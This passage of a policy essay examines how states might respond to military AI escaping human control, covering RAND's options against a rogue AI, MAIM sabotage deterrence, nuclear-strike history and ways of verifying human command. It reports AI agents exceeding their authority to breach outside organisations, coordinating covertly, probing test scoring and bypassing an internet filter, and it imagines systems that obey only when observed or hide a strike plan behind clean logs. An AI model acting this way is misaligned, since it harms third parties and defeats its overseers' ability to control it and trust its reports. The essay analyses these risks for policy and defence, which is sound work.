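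The prospects are far worse if the system has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines three extreme measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and the release of other AI to hunt the rogue one. It leaves out the local steps an army would try first, such as cutting power to data centres.

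A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. The strongest fields come from explosions less than about 100 kilometres up, each of which covers only about 100,000 square kilometres with a very powerful pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, so many data centres might survive. Military command systems, which governments often shield against such pulses, would probably suffer less damage than the hospitals and power grids around them.

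Other nuclear powers also could not tell these explosions from the start of a nuclear attack, and might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer considers the option unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

He is only slightly more hopeful about the other two measures. The internet has so many routes and owners that a complete shutdown would probably fail, and even a partial one would badly disrupt food supplies, hospitals and the government's own response. Hunter AI would be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would work, and people could lose control of it too. Vermeer concludes that these tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should focus on preventing such a situation and planning for it. A defence ministry therefore has reason to act before the system spreads beyond one building.

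### When company agents broke their limits

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI went beyond their authority and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking part in a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

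Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It took OpenAI that long even though no enemy was jamming its communications and the agents had left tens of thousands of messages behind.

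On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

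OpenAI's first pause was also short. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

OpenAI's second pause went further than its first. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only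 once it was confident in new safeguards. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Governments mostly investigated and negotiated. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up their channel for AI incidents. None of these steps required a company to switch anything off, and the companies chose how long their pauses would last.

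### Why a company's pause says little about an army at war

The companies' behaviour is modestly encouraging because it suggests that competition does not always override caution. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet each gave up some time and probably some money after its agents misbehaved. OpenAI also held back a finished model over a fault that its own tests had found.

But the companies gave up much less than an army would. OpenAI's August pause stopped it from training future models, which is like a ministry postponing an upgrade while the existing air defences keep working. OpenAI lost two weeks of training and part of its lead, and a rival might have released a better product in that time, but the pause did not expose it to attack. In the imaginary city, two weeks without the air-defence AI led to 210 hits.

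OpenAI also faced a victim that could speak publicly and the prospect of questions from senators, whereas an army can classify an incident. The agents were also weak opponents. They were trying to understand a test, and nothing METR reported suggests they had prepared to survive a shutdown.

The Pentagon reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran. This example is closer to the case of an army at war, but Pentagon officials may never have feared the model.

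## Would a state tolerate such a system in a rival's hands?

A government might hesitate to switch off its own air-defence AI in the middle of a war, but it has no such reason to leave an enemy's running. However, it cannot switch off the enemy's system itself, and it may not learn that anything is wrong until the system does something its owner never ordered.

### Why a rival's loss of control is dangerous

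A government can keep its promises about a weapon only if it controls that weapon. If a rival's AI pursues aims of its own, a state gains little by threatening the rival or making concessions to it, because the rival can't call the system off. The system might also attack countries that have no quarrel with its owner.

A government's apology for an AI failure would also mean less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that governments usually settle a misunderstanding by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. AI failures are often hard to explain, and a government that can't explain one can't credibly promise that it won't happen again.

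Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest, tentatively, that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep their forces under human control. It would only have to consider the people in control less dangerous than a machine that pursues military goals without compassion, even if it didn't trust them. The statement on nuclear launch decisions that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 is consistent with this idea, and so is the separate, broader understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. A cautious state has another selfish reason to care, since a reckless rival can push it into delegating more to its own machines.

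The best example of this shared interest is probably Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm; the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. Still, Americans were safer because a Soviet officer was free to reject the computer's warning.

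### Warn the rival or let it fail?

A state can also benefit from a rival's failure. If the rival's AI is holding back interceptors to guard a data centre, the rival's cities are easier to bomb. An intelligence service that notices this has to decide whether to tell the rival.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the failure is worth 10 to the government that has noticed it if the system leaves that government's country alone, and −100 if the system attacks it. Warning the rival, which then fixes the fault, is worth 0. If *s* is the chance of an attack, silence is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 100*s*, or 10 − 110*s*, so the government stays silent if *s* is below about 9 per cent. A distant power that puts the chance at 2 per cent stays silent, while a neighbour that puts it at 20 per cent warns the rival.

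War strengthens the temptation, because the enemy's weapons are already attacking and may not do much more harm if the enemy loses control of them. But once the government wants a ceasefire, it needs an enemy that can make those weapons stop.

A state might even try to cause the failure by feeding false data to the rival's sensors or forging its orders. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find a similar problem with "active shields", hypothetical weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. The enemy would want to trick the shield into staying locked, and the owner might want to trick it into firing first. When negotiating the unlocking conditions, each side would argue for ones it secretly knew how to fake.

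The rival also has to believe the warning. A state told to switch off its air defences immediately because they have gone wrong will suspect a trick. Convincing evidence might reveal a spy or a tapped cable, so the intelligence service that gathered it would want to keep it secret. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up for AI incidents would help deliver a warning, but would do less to persuade the other side that it is true.

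### The proposal to deter with sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a harsher response with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They want to turn this expectation into a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

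The threats would escalate roughly as follows:

1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has got.
2. Covert sabotage degrades the training of its models.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the power supplies they need.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

A gradual approach gives the rival chances to back down. It also lets the attacker see whether a mild step has worked before trying a more dangerous one.

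In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare the scheme to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Like that campaign, it would disrupt a project before completion, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. This could give one country an overwhelming lead, or produce a system that nobody controls.

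The threat of attack works only if the state making it can see that its rival is building such a system in time to act. The rival must also know roughly what would provoke an attack and believe that the other state is able and willing to carry it out. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from a research institute that favours halting the most advanced AI development, adds that nobody should be able to build the dangerous system without doing something that would provoke an attack.

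The scheme gives states only a limited reason to keep humans in control of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a superintelligence would threaten other states whether its owner lost control of it or used it to dominate them. A state that proved its people were in command would therefore still be a target. However, Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat against a state to its use of especially risky methods, such as letting AI design its successors with very little oversight. That would give the state some reason to keep people involved in its AI research, but not necessarily in its military operations.

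### What the critics say

MIRI's main objection to the red line is that AI does a bit more of the research each year, so a state can approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research, even if nobody aimed for that. Developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that the proposers underestimate how hard it is to follow a rival's progress.

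Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage may also slow a project without stopping it. Developers who find a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy. MIRI reports that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. The exercises were few, and their organisers had to guess how well sabotage would work. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that stolen models could also help a rival keep up.

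Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND pointed to the risk of war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion for a danger point that neither could identify, which might produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The RAND critique also questions whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage still loses the project, which is roughly the same loss that sabotage would have caused.

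Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states will spy on each other's projects and prepare attacks whatever anyone recommends, so it is better for them to discuss limits. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. They add that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

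Vague threats can work. But an attack on a power grid is obvious when it happens, whereas a rival may not know that it has crossed a line in AI research until its data centre is attacked. The comparison with Iran is also a poor guide to a confrontation between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly enough to tempt anyone into a preventive war. He expects progress to come in many uneven steps, and says neither Washington nor Beijing seems to see a decisive moment approaching. He wants each government to hide, disperse and protect its own AI programmes, and to promise not to attack the other's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Greater resilience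 would make a surprise attack less rewarding, but it would also make an AI that had escaped its owner's control harder for anyone, including the owner, to shut down.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

The history of nuclear weapons is the best record of what governments do when a rival is about to acquire something they fear. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it contained nuclear fuel. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. The Syrian government denied that the site was a reactor and didn't retaliate. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

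*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that states were more likely to attack a country's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when they had already fought that country and when it was highly autocratic. So governments do sometimes use force to stop a rival from building a weapon.

Strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme used a slower method, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Syria never rebuilt its reactor. The bombing of Iran didn't settle that conflict, and the United States was at war with Iran the following year.

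None of these targets belonged to a country that already had nuclear weapons or was nearly as strong as a superpower. China in the early 1960s is therefore a closer match for a rival in AI. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the American response to China's nuclear programme in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

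American analysts had expected China to test a plutonium bomb, but the debris came from a bomb made with enriched uranium, which they hadn't thought China could produce yet. An attack on the plutonium facilities might have started a war without stopping China from building the bomb.

In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union didn't carry one out.

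The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb partly because people in Beijing controlled it. A State Department study by Robert Johnson had argued that China would be cautious with its new weapon, since using it would invite an overwhelming American response. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI with its own military objectives, because the threat of retaliation might not deter it, or its objectives might not include protecting the country that built it. A government would therefore have more reason to act against such a system than the United States had to act against the Chinese bomb in 1964.

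But the main reason for holding back, the risk of nuclear retaliation, would remain. China's leaders could lose control of one military system and still command their nuclear missiles, and they might use them if American bombs fell on a Chinese headquarters. An attack would be much safer if the system's owner asked for it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who blamed a rogue AI wanted China's help within days. A government that found a rival's system out of control might do better to offer help than to attack.

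### What an attacker could hit

Projects to train advanced AI are in some ways easier targets than nuclear plants. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily, where ordinary bombs might not reach them. Most AI companies have poor security, a few suppliers make the best chips, and a wrecked data centre releases no radiation.

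A military AI already in service is harder to destroy than one still being trained, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so copies can run at many separate sites. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of ten sites and less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying all of a hundred. Destroying most of the sites might cripple a training project that needs them all working together, but a fielded system might survive on one copy, and smaller models may already be inside the weapons.

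Sabotage works better against a dangerous system that a rival is still building than against one it has already deployed. But a state that acts early has to start a confrontation over what the system might become, because the system hasn't yet shown any aims of its own.

Military AI may also share networks with nuclear forces. According to Fujimoto and Benz, connecting nuclear command and communications is one of the five lines of effort in JADC2, the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces. An enemy who attacked the AI in that network might seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. In the wargame on hacking nuclear command, some teams that feared losing contact with their forces responded by automating the launch or delegating it in advance. A state that threatened to sabotage its rival's command network to preserve human control could therefore reduce human control over nuclear launches.

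### Can a state prove that people are in command?

Arms control has sometimes let a state prove something about a weapon without revealing how it works. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, with little disruption to the missile force.

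No instrument measures obedience in a comparable way. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Logs aren't enough either. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command AI that shows flawless authentication records while secretly working towards a pre-emptive strike.

Patell and Guest identify two further gaps. A state would have to show that it had no secret systems, which might require tracking much of the computing power in the country. It would also have to show that nobody had altered a model since the inspection. They discuss whether a powerful AI would help its owner attack others, but both problems apply equally to showing that a weapon obeys.

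A rival could at least watch a recall test. Observers might choose 20 drones at random from a large fleet and see whether they return when ordered. If one drone in ten failed to obey, the chance of all 20 returning would be about 12 per cent, so the test would probably reveal the problem. The observers wouldn't need to see the software, although the owner would worry that they might record the signal. But the test would show only that the recall works in peacetime, and a system with its own objectives might obey only when it was being observed.

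Physical limits are easier to inspect and harder for software to evade. An undersea drone that carries fuel for 30 days can't fight for a year unless someone refuels it. Patell and Guest think simple software limits, such as a lock that disables a weapon outside a permitted area, would also be easier to agree on than rules about who attacked first. The lock depends only on the weapon's position, though an enemy may be able to fake that. A headquarters AI has no fuel supply to limit, but an inspector could check that a person can cut its power and that the weapons it directs then stop firing.

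A promise to keep human control has one advantage over the promise Patell and Guest study, that the United States wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. They model a state that may be restrained or aggressive and a rival who can't tell which. Spending money now to look peaceful doesn't show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state would also pay to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in their basic model it deters an aggressive state only if it is at least as large as what the state would gain, so a loss of reputation worth 20 won't stop a state for which dominance is worth 100.

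An aggressive government usually wants its weapons to obey it as much as a peaceful one does, so a smaller penalty for breaking a promise of human control may be enough to make the promise believable. The exception is a government that is losing a war and expects to be saved by a weapon it cannot recall.

Governments may resist inspections anyway. Fujimoto and Benz note that decades of negotiation have failed to produce a formal system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, partly because much of the research, like AI research, has civilian uses. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Patell and Guest add that a public gesture can backfire. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons to reassure its rivals, they might conclude that it had built something new.
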